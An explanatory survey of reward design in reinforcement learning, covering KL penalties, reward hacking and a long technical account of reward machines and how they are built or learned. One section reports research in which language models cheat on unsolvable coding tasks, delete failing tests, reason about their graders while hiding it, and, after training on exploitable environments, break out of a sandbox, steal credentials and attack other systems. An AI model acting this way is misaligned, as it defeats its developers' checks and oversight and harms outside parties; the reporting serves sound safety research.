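**KL limits.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had an effect like stopping training early. The language model drifted less, but at any given divergence its gold score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on their robots, using a second network to estimate how far the agent had strayed from the training data. This made the results worse because the agent learned to exploit that network's errors as well.

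Whether a KL penalty can work depends on how common extreme errors in the learned reward are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the learned reward into the true value and an error. If the true value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and very rarely extreme, as in a normal distribution, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the best policy grow without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are much more common, a policy can get an enormous reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, yet be no better than that model.

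Suppose the starting model writes a certain nonsense response once in a million responses, and the reward model gives it a score of a million. A new model that writes it once in a thousand responses has a KL divergence of only about 0.006 from the starting model, but its average score rises by about 1,000, even if its other responses are no better.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found none. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually high. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the errors of real reward models probably aren't independent of quality, and later models may have heavier tails. Capping the scores removes the extreme case, though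 an agent can still exploit smaller errors below the cap.

### What laboratories use and what still goes wrong

Leading laboratories still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports that the company pays crowd workers for tasks that include choosing between responses. It also describes training the model towards the values in a written constitution.

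Human judgements are now one source of reward among several. With AI feedback, people write the criteria and a language model uses them to compare responses. A rubric breaks the criteria into points that a judge can check one at a time. The judge may be a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning and a verdict instead of just producing a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies found a difference between a judge's accuracy on fixed tests and how well a policy trained with it performs, so the trained model still needs testing even when the judge writes out its reasoning.

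In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer or test the code, which gives a verifiable reward. There is no reward network to exploit, but a check is still a proxy for what the designer wants. Code can pass the tests without solving the problem, and an agent with enough access to the computer can change the tests. These methods matter more now that laboratories train models to reason at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its reasoning models use reinforcement learning to learn to try different strategies and recognise mistakes, and it lists changes to grading among its safety improvements. It is harder to establish how much of the reward comes from people, AI judges and automatic checks.

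Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in its reward or grader. One way to test for it is to give a model programming problems that have no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party digest of Anthropic's report on its April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such problems, and on 20.0% when the instructions told it not to. Both rates were lower than those of any earlier Claude model. Elsewhere, the model sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the code. Rates on impossible problems greatly overstate how often a model cheats in normal use, but they show that telling the model not to cheat only partly works.

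Models can also reason about how they will be graded, rewarded or monitored, instead of only about the task. OpenAI calls this "metagaming". If the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". The distinction is useful because a model may mention the grader and still do the work honestly. However, OpenAI measures metagaming only in the model's written reasoning, and it reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there.

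In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger tested what happens if nobody prevents reward hacking. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat in training. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

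The researchers chose the environments for their flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how common such behaviour is after normal training. They think it plausibly represents a training run without Anthropic's usual precautions, and write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. The trained model would also have been hard to catch, because it behaved well when a test had no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving.

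## What is a reward machine, and how does it speed up learning?

A designer wants a robot to deliver coffee to an office without breaking the decorations on the floor. If the robot's state records only its position, no ordinary reward function can express this task. Entering the office should earn a reward of 1 if the robot has already visited the coffee maker and 0 if it hasn't, but its position is the same in both cases. Such a reward is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on earlier events as well as on the current state and action.

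The coffee robot in earlier examples avoided the problem because its state also recorded whether it held coffee. Designers can add such facts by hand, but long tasks need many of them. A reward machine is a more systematic solution. It is a finite-state machine (a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them) that determines the reward at each stage.

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines partly to speed up learning. An agent normally receives a reward after each step without access to the rule that produced it. Since a person usually wrote that rule, the agent can be given it too. The agent can then calculate what the same step would have earned at a different stage of the task.

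### The parts of a reward machine

As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, one for each stage of the task.
- u₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task. For a task that never ends, such as a patrol, F is empty.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the events that are true at this step, and returns the next machine state.
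- δᵣ is the state-reward function. For each machine state, it returns the reward function R(s, a, s′) that applies during that stage.

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns a number for each combination of machine state and events. That is enough for the coffee task.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) supplies the events. It returns {coffee} when a step takes the robot to the coffee maker, {office} when it enters the office, {decoration} when it steps on a decoration, and an empty set for most other steps. The methods in this section assume that L never makes a mistake. The machine for the coffee task has two ordinary states and an end:

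| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee yet | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀, no coffee yet | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀, no coffee yet | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁, has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁, has coffee | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

A bonus for the pick-up would go in the first row, where the robot can collect it only once, so the robot could no longer earn more reward by repeatedly picking up and putting down.

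### Why position and stage together are enough

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces a short run on a 12 by 9 grid. The robot starts one cell to the right of the coffee maker and two cells above the office. It moves left, right, down and down. Beginning with the starting cell, the labels are empty, {coffee}, empty, empty and {office}. The machine stays in u₀ until the coffee event, then stays in u₁ until the office event ends the task with a reward of 1.

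The robot passes through its starting cell twice on this run, and it should go left the first time and down the second. A policy that depends only on position can't do both, but one that also depends on the machine state can.

The pair (s, u) has the Markov property. The next position depends only on the current position and the action. The labelling function determines the events from that one step, and the next machine state depends only on those events and the current machine state. The probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is therefore p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and zero otherwise. The reward depends on the same quantities and not on earlier history.

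The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP, here with 108 positions times two stages, plus an end state. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this the cross-product baseline. It makes the task learnable but doesn't use the machine's rules to learn faster. If the robot enters the office without coffee, the baseline learns only that entering the office earns nothing at the first stage.

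### Learning about every stage from one step

Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) get more out of the same visit. After each real step from s to s′, the algorithm goes through every machine state ū and works out what would have happened there. The next machine state would have been ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward r̄ would have come from δᵣ(ū). The algorithm then updates the Q-value for each ū:

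Q(s, ū, a) ← Q(s, ū, a) + α [ r̄ + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, ū′, a′) − Q(s, ū, a) ]

where α is the learning rate. If the step would have ended the task, the term with γ drops out.

Suppose the robot steps down into the office without coffee, all Q-values are 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The real experience gives a reward of 0 in u₀, but the counterfactual experience gives a reward of 1 in u₁, so the Q-value of stepping down with coffee rises to 0.5. Later the robot, still without coffee, steps down into the cell above the office. The Q-value of taking that step with coffee moves halfway from 0 to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it rises to 0.225. By the time the robot first picks up coffee, it may already have learned most of the route to the office.

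The made-up experiences are accurate because the machine state doesn't affect how the robot moves. If a full cup made the robot slower, its physical state would have to include the cup, and steps without a cup would no longer show what happens with one. CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. Q-learning is off-policy, and when its Q-values are stored in a table, CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

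"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward machine. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) points out that a machine may require one event before another when the opposite order would sometimes be quicker. The agent then learns the best policy that follows this unnecessary order.

The 2018 paper used an earlier form of the idea, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When Q-values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, whereas CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. CRM is much easier to add to existing algorithms because it only adds extra experiences to those the algorithm learns from. In one comparison the two performed about equally well, but CRM's network needed three layers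 of 1,024 units, while each QRM network needed six layers of 64.

### Learning one stage at a time

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) divides the task into options. An option is a policy for part of a task, with rules for when it starts and stops. HRM creates one option for each pair of connected machine states, and each option's only goal is to move the machine from the first state to the second. A high-level policy chooses which option to run next.

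For a task that requires both coffee and mail, in either order, the machine has four non-terminal states and one terminal state. Five options move between states: getting coffee first, getting mail first, getting coffee after mail, getting mail after coffee, and making the delivery. Four more options stay in the same state, but Toro Icarte and colleagues left these out of their experiments because no good policy needed them. The high-level policy can learn to fetch whichever item is closer first.

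Each option receives the machine's reward, plus a bonus r⁺ when it reaches its target state or an adjustment r⁻ when it moves the machine to some other state. In the grid experiments, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0. The coffee option is therefore rewarded at the coffee maker, so the agent can learn something useful before it completes a whole delivery. HRM also updates all the options after every step, much as CRM does for machine states.

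The drawback is that an option takes no account of what comes after it. Suppose there are two coffee makers:

| Coffee maker | Steps from start | Steps from there to the office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the coffee option's bonus is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 at the near coffee maker and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 at the far one, so the option learns to go to the near one. But the delivery would be worth only 0.21 via the near coffee maker, compared with 0.39 via the far one. The high-level policy can't correct this, even with more training, because it can choose "get coffee" but not which coffee maker to visit.

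CRM and QRM avoid the detour because, as *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, their estimates for one stage build on the values of the next. Picking up coffee close to the office is worth more than picking it up far away, and that difference carries back to the estimates for the first stage.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proves how fast a hierarchical learner converges on never-ending tasks. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error of its Q-values falls roughly in proportion to 1/k after k rounds of updates. But these Q-values describe the best choice among the available options, so the learner may converge quickly on the longer route.

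### Shaping from the machine

A reward machine can also supply the potentials for potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward without changing the optimal policies. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can make any event happen in a single step. They compute the value v of each machine state by value iteration, applying the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

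In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the end has a value of 0. From u₁, one step can earn the reward of 1, so v(u₁) = 1. From u₀, the best first step leads to u₁, so v(u₀) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The potential of each state is minus its value, so it is −0.9 for u₀, −1 for u₁ and 0 for the end.

| What happens | Reward from the machine | Extra reward from shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Stay without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
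| Pick up coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| Stay with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| Deliver coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The agent has only a slight incentive to fetch coffee, because each step with coffee earns 0.1 instead of 0.09. But breaking a decoration immediately earns 0.9 or 1. The designer can't fix this by giving good and bad endings different potentials, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

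Shaping still leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A robot that wanders forever without coffee collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as one that breaks a decoration on its first step. A robot that delivers the coffee also gets a total of 0.9 from shaping, plus the discounted reward for the delivery. But a robot that has not yet found the office has no evidence that delivering coffee earns more.

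This kind of shaping works only for simple reward machines, because the calculation ignores the environment's states and actions. It also gives every position within a stage the same potential, so it doesn't guide the robot across the room to the coffee maker. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) addresses this with numeric features, such as the distance to the next location.

### Experiments on grids

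The 2018 experiments compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning and two hierarchical methods. In the office world, the agents learned four tasks in rotation over 30 trials. QRM soon solved every task optimally, the hierarchical methods converged to worse policies, and Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the available training steps.

In the 2020 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues repeated the office experiment with 60 trials and the newer methods. The four tasks were to deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations, always without breaking a decoration. CRM quickly learned to solve all of them optimally. HRM learned faster at first but levelled off below the optimum. When the only task was to deliver both items, CRM was still ahead, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller. That makes sense, because with one task there are fewer other stages that the agent can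 learn about from each step.

The Minecraft-like maps have ten tasks in which the agent gathers materials and makes things from them. To make a bridge, for example, it must get iron and wood, in either order, and then use a factory. Over ten random maps with six trials each, the methods ranked much as before, but the gap was much wider. Rewards were so sparse that Q-learning by itself had almost no chance of succeeding.

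HRM's shortfall may be smaller than the 2018 charts suggest for hierarchical methods, because those charts showed discounted reward, which exaggerates small delays. If the best route takes 100 steps and an agent takes 104, the agent scores 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 of the maximum at a discount factor of 0.9. The later paper used average reward per step, and on that measure the same agent scores 0.96 of the maximum.

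Shaping improved CRM and Q-learning in the office world but made HRM worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues were not certain why, but they found that a few settings of the bonus and the starting Q-values reversed the result.

The starting values may also explain why shaping helped the other methods. Every Q-value in the grid experiments began at 2, although no policy for the coffee task can earn more than 1. Such high starting values make an agent try each action many times before giving up on it. Shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to the starting values, so the shaped agent learned as if it had started at 1.1 without coffee and 1 with it, and could drop bad actions sooner. If the potential had been positive instead of negative, the starting values would have been 2.9 and 3, so the minus sign may have mattered more than the slight encouragement to fetch coffee.

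### Experiments with continuous movement

In the water world, the agent pushes itself around a box of moving coloured balls and must touch them in a given order. In the hardest tasks, it fails if it touches a ball of the wrong colour. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the methods use neural networks instead of a table of Q-values. CRM again reached the best policies, both on ten tasks together and on a single one, and HRM again learned faster at the start. Shaping made every method worse in the multitask experiment. Each of the ten maps had only two trials, but the results agree with those from the grids.

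CRM and HRM differed most clearly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints. The first task was to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Each lap earned a reward of 1,000, with a small penalty for effort. Over 20 runs, CRM averaged 9 laps by the end of training and HRM about 6. CRM learned to slow down before each point so that it could turn quickly. HRM ran at full speed until it reached the point, because its option ended there, and then overshot.

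The cross-product baseline used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. After 30 million steps and more than three days of computing, it was still no better than a random policy. Without counterfactual experiences, the agent almost never completed a lap by chance, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed the second task to favour HRM. The runner had to pass a row of points and got its only large reward at the last one. HRM did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. CRM took about 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Imagining the agent at a later stage, as CRM does, doesn't help here because the agent must physically reach the last point before any stage gives the large reward. HRM gives the agent a bonus at every point, and running to each one as fast as possible is close to the best policy for the whole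 task.

So CRM is probably the better default. HRM is worth trying when the stages hardly affect one another, or when learning a good policy quickly matters more than eventually finding the best one.

### What the extra updates cost

Both methods learn from fewer environment steps by doing more computation per step. At each step, CRM makes one update for every machine state and HRM makes one for every option, across all the tasks the agent is learning.

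| Experiment | Cross-product baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office world, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like maps, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

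The extra computing time is small for a single task with a neural network, where a graphics processor can handle the extra experiences in parallel. With ten tasks it is large, and CRM takes about 38 times as long as the baseline on the Minecraft-like maps. On a physical robot, where every step takes time and causes wear, the extra computation would still be worthwhile. In a very fast simulator, running the baseline for longer might work better, unless the reward is so sparse that the baseline never finds it. For machines with too many states to update at every step, the 2018 paper suggests updating a random subset.

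### What a reward machine can express

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can also express a reward that depends on the history, as long as a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the relevant histories. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition. The pattern for a successful delivery is any number of uneventful steps, then coffee, then more steps that reach neither a decoration nor the office, then the office. Patrols, tasks whose parts can be done in either order, and rules such as "never step on a decoration" can also be written as regular expressions.

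A reward machine can't handle tasks that require unbounded counting, because it has a finite number of states. Suppose the robot must collect however many letters are in the mail room and then make exactly that many coffees. If there can be 0 to 10 letters, there are eleven possible counts, so a machine with ten states must be in the same state after at least two of them. It then rewards the same number of coffees in both cases, which is wrong for one of them. A machine with more states can count higher, but it still has a limit.

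In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) added counters that the machine can raise, lower and compare with zero. With these, a version of the mail task in which the robot must also deliver all the mail needs three ordinary states and two counters, however many letters there are. An ordinary reward machine for this task grows with the maximum number of letters, and Bester and colleagues needed complex programs to generate one. They also extended CRM to go through every counter value as well as every machine state.

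In another test, an agent had to observe one symbol N times, then two other symbols, then a fourth symbol N times. A single counting automaton covered every N, and the agent needed fewer steps to learn with it than with reward machines. Part of that saving reflects how the comparison was set up, because the reward-machine method had to learn a separate policy for each N.

A compact machine can still leave a hard learning problem, because the agent's policy has to take the counters into account. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) studies a maze in which the agent must find a treasure and return along exactly the same path. Counters can encode the path as one large number, but there are 4ⁿ possible paths of n moves, or about a million for ten moves.

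Their alternative is a stack, a list in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. On the way in, the machine adds each of the agent's moves to the stack. On the way back, the agent must do the opposite of the move on top, and the machine then removes that move. The policy therefore needs only the top item, which has four possible values however long the path is.

Agents that saw only the top of the stack learned to solve mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while agents that saw the whole stack solved only the smallest. A counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning also solved only the smallest. With counterfactual updates it solved none, probably because it needed exponentially many updates and the episodes had a time limit. On a task that suited counters, the counting automaton with counterfactual updates did about as well as the top-of-stack agent. Two counters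 can in principle simulate any computer program, which one stack cannot, so neither stacks nor counters are better for every task.

Other extensions aim to make the machines easier to write. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2022), one machine can call another, as a program calls a subroutine. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the separate labelling function by putting formulas about the agent's observations directly on the transitions. Its methods matched the results of existing reward machine methods. Such formulas are easy to read when an observation contains coordinates or speeds, but a formula that recognises a cup of coffee in a camera image would be much harder to write.

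## Where does a reward machine's structure come from?

A designer who writes a reward machine by hand has to choose its stages, events and rewards, and can get any of them wrong. Several methods automate part of this work by translating a logical formula, combining plans, or inferring the machine from an agent's experience or a demonstrator's policy. More recently, researchers have had language models write the machine from a task description.

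### Translating a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Computer scientists first used it to specify and check the behaviour of computer systems. It adds four operators to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- **X a:** a is true at the next step.
- **F a:** a is true now or at some later step.
- **G a:** a is true now and at every later step.
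- **a U b:** b happens eventually, and a stays true until then.

The coffee task becomes

G ¬decoration ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office)

In words, the robot must never step on a decoration, and at some point it must reach the coffee maker and afterwards the office.

Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, showed how to turn such formulas into reward machines. They use a version of LTL for finite histories and pay the reward at every step where the history so far satisfies the formula. With the formula above, this goes wrong after the delivery. Every longer history also contains coffee followed by the office, so the robot would earn 1 on each later step just for avoiding decorations. The formula therefore needs another clause:

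G(coffee → G(office ↔ final))

Here "final" is true only at the last step of the history. Once the robot has coffee, it must be in the office at the last step and at no earlier one, so the formula is true only at the moment of delivery.

A program then translates the formula into a finite automaton, which reads the events one step at a time and is in an accepting state whenever the history satisfies the formula. Each state of the automaton corresponds to what the robot still has to do:

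| State | Still required | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Coffee, then office | Carrying, after coffee; Closed, after a decoration |
| Carrying | Office | Delivered, after the office; Closed, after a decoration |
| Delivered (accepting) | Nothing | Closed, after any further step |
| Closed | Impossible to satisfy | Closed |

To turn a formula's automaton into a reward machine, the program keeps the automaton's states and gives a reward of 1 on every transition into the accepting state. If the designer supplies several formulas, the program runs their automata in parallel and adds up the rewards. Two automata with four states each produce a machine with at most 16 states.

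A single formula can also produce a very large automaton, whose size in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length. The function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is 65,536 for n = 4 and over 4 billion for n = 5. Camacho and colleagues point out that existing translation tools still work well in practice. The same method also accepts regular expressions and several other formal languages, and algorithms such as CRM can use the machines produced from any of them.

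A formula can be much shorter than the machine it describes. For the task of building a bridge from wood and iron, collected in either order, Camacho and colleagues write F(wood ∧ F factory) ∧ F(iron ∧ F factory). The later factory visit always comes after both materials have been collected, although the formula may seem to allow a separate visit for each. Checking such details takes some skill, and a designer who forgets the clause about the final step gets a machine that keeps giving reward forever.

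### Tasks with no time limit

"Eventually" sets no deadline, whereas a discounted reward favours early success. Suppose a robot can either take a lift that reaches the office half the time and otherwise jams permanently, or wait at a door that someone opens with a probability of 0.1% per step. Waiting delivers the coffee eventually with probability 1, so it is better according to the formula. But if delivery earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the lift is worth 0.5 and waiting only about 0.09.

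Waiting is better only if the discount factor is above about 0.999, and that threshold depends on how often the door opens, which the robot doesn't know in advance. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. It also reports a general result by Alur and colleagues that, for some formulas, no discounted reward yields the right optimal policy in every environment.

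An algorithm could instead directly maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but it is difficult to guarantee success after a finite amount of practice. The usual standard is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that the learned policy is close to the best one with high probability. The amount of practice may depend on the number of states and actions and on the accuracy required, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

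Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a pair of environments to explain why this is impossible. In a version with buttons, one button opens the office and the other locks the robot out for good, but each press has only a small probability p of doing anything. With unlimited time, repeatedly pressing the right button is certain to succeed and repeatedly pressing the wrong one is certain to fail, however small p is. But the probability that N practice presses all do nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the robot can then only guess which button is right. For 10,000 presses, this probability is 37% if p is one in 10,000 and 99% if p is one in a million, so no fixed amount of practice is enough for every p.

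Yang and colleagues proved that a PAC guarantee is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps. This excludes "eventually reach the office" and "never step on a decoration". In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee is possible for "never" rules. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on their button-like environment, the practice needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

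The simplest remedy is a deadline. If the robot has 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the right button works with a probability of at most 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by no more than that. Jothimurugan and colleagues add that guarantees are also possible if the designer knows a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. The impossibility result concerns the worst-case environment. An agent may still learn an open-ended task well in an ordinary building, but nobody can tell from a finite amount of practice alone that it has.

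### Combining plans

Instead of writing a formula, a designer can list high-level actions with their requirements and effects. For example, using the factory requires wood and iron, using the toolshed requires wood and grass, and either action produces a bridge. A planning program then finds the sequences of actions that reach the goal.

Earlier methods built a reward machine from a single plan, so an agent might have to search for distant iron before collecting the grass next to it. Varricchione and colleagues avoid this by computing every partial-order plan, which fixes the order of two actions only where the order matters. Their machine accepts any of these plans and gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal.

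The best policy under this machine is provably at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any one of the plans. It is also the fastest policy overall, provided the designer's list includes the events a fastest policy goes through. If the designer leaves out grass, the agent may never learn to build the rope bridge.

In tests on ten maps for each of three Minecraft-like tasks, agents with the more permissive machine ended up with higher rewards but took longer to learn. In one example, the agent had to get either gold or a gem. With all the plans, it finished in 60 steps. With only the plan for reaching gold by a rope bridge, it took 63, and with only the iron-bridge plan, it still could not finish after 10 million training steps. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so this approach suits tasks with a short list of high-level actions.

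### Learning the machine from experience

Sometimes the agent receives rewards but nobody has written down the rule behind them. If the agent has a labelling function, it can record the events and rewards of each run as a trace, then look for a reward machine that fits the traces.

In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues treated finding a reward machine's structure as a discrete optimisation problem, for tasks in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. Suppose a button in the corridor starts a coffee maker in a closed kitchen. The corridor looks the same before and after the robot presses the button, but the best next action is different, so the robot needs a machine state to record the press. Their method looks for a machine with a limited number of states that predicts which events can come next. It uses Tabu search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a machine and keeps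 a list of recent attempts to avoid repeating them.

Xu and colleagues (2020) instead looked for the smallest machine that reproduces every observed reward, and alternated this search with reinforcement learning. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe the procedure in detail, since their own method extends it:

1. Start with a guess at the machine and train the agent with it, using QRM.
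2. Compare the rewards in each new trace with those the machine predicts.
3. If they differ, save the trace as a counterexample.
4. Find the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples, and return to training.

For step 4, the program writes the problem as a set of constraints. A true-or-false variable for each possible transition records whether the machine moves from state p to state q after a given label. Other variables record the reward for each state and label, and the state the machine reaches after each observed sequence. The constraints require that each state and label lead to exactly one next state, and that the rewards match the traces. A standard constraint solver looks for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, so the first machine it finds is the smallest.

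Suppose two people in an office each want a coffee, so the robot earns a reward only if it collects two cups before entering. The agent doesn't know this rule and records these traces:

| Trace | Events | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | 0 |
| 2 | Coffee, coffee, office | 0, 0, 1 |
| 3 | Coffee, office | 0, 0 |

The smallest machine that fits the first two traces has two states, because reaching the office gives a reward of 0 in one trace and 1 in the other. The first coffee moves the machine from A to B, the second leaves it in B, and reaching the office in B gives a reward of 1. An agent trained with this machine collects only one cup to save time, which produces trace 3. The machine predicts a reward of 1 at the office, but the agent gets 0.

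No other two-state machine fits all three traces. The office gives a reward of 1 after two coffees and 0 after one or none, so the machine would have to be in one state after two coffees and in the other after one or none. But if the first coffee leaves the machine in its starting state, the second does too. The solver therefore adds a third state, which lets the machine distinguish zero, one and two cups. The traces still don't determine what a third cup does, so the solver could choose a machine in which it resets the count.

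Here the agent found the error by following its wrong machine. It may not find an error that hides a better option. If tea would also earn a reward but the agent's machine gives none for it, the agent has no reason to fetch tea. The proof that these methods eventually reach an optimal policy therefore requires the agent to keep exploring at random, and it puts no limit on how long this will take.

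Varricchione and colleagues point out two other practical problems. The agent must first complete the task by chance, which is unlikely when rewards are sparse. It may also have to relearn its policies for each new machine, although Xu and colleagues' method transfers some of them when it can.

### Noisy rewards

Exact matching also fails when rewards are noisy. If a delivery earns 1.03 one day and 0.97 the next for the same sequence of events, no ordinary reward machine fits both traces. If the events differ between the two days, a machine may fit both traces, but only by adding states to account for the noise.

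Corazza and colleagues therefore let each transition give a random reward with some average. Only the averages affect which policy is optimal, so their algorithm doesn't need to learn the full distributions. The designer supplies a bound on the noise, and the solver accepts any average within that distance of every matching observation. With a bound of 0.1, rewards of 1.03 and 0.97 are both consistent with any average from 0.93 to 1.07. The algorithm then sets the average halfway between the lowest and highest observed rewards, here 1.00. When a new reward doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages, and looks for a new structure only if that fails.

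The method converges to an optimal policy in the limit if the solver can distinguish different average rewards despite the noise. For example, a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 has a different average from one between 0 and 1, but with a noise bound of 0.5 the solver could treat them as the same.

Corazza and colleagues tested their method on a grid where an agent mines ore and sells it at fluctuating prices, and on a small farming task. The method learned an optimal policy in both. Xu and colleagues' method ran out of time on both because it kept searching for larger machines. A simpler alternative, which repeats each surprising run and averages the rewards, learned more slowly in the mine and got stuck on the farm, where the same run seldom happens twice. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well, so allowing for noise barely hurt performance in these small tasks.

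### Inferring the machine from a policy

A demonstrator's behaviour can reveal the stages of a task even without observed rewards. In the earlier coffee example, the robot went left from its starting cell on the first visit and down on the second. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same cell after two histories, those histories must have led the machine to different states.

In 2025, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay used this principle to infer reward machines when the labelling function is known. A solver finds a machine that separates every such pair of histories, and inverse reinforcement learning then finds the rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed the need for a labelling function. Its solver also chooses a label for each cell, so it has to infer which cells matter.

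Histories longer than |S| × u² steps provably add no information, where |S| is the number of cells and u is the maximum number of machine states. There are only |S| × u² combinations of a cell, a state of the true machine and a state of the candidate machine, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the repeats leaves both machines in the same final states. For 16 cells and four machine states, the limit is 256 steps.

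In practice, histories of nine steps were enough for a task in which a robot patrols four rooms on a 4 by 4 grid. But these produced 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to separate, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed an active version that starts with shorter histories and finds many machines that fit. It then queries the pairs of histories that best divide these candidates. If half the candidates put two histories in the same state, finding that the demonstrator acts differently after them eliminates that half.

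With the larger of two sample sizes, the active method recovered the true machine and labels in 96.6% of 30 trials, apart from the arbitrary names of states and labels. Random questions left 378 candidates on average. The active method also took about half as long as using all the histories and stored less than 1% as much data about the pairs.

Shehab and colleagues describe the method as a foundation, not yet a practical tool. It assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally under the maximum entropy model, and that the learner can look up the exact action probabilities after any history. The method can't tell two stages apart if they never lead to different behaviour. The labels also belong to particular cells, so a robot that has learned which cell is the pick-up point in one warehouse would not recognise the one in another.

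### Generating the machine from a description

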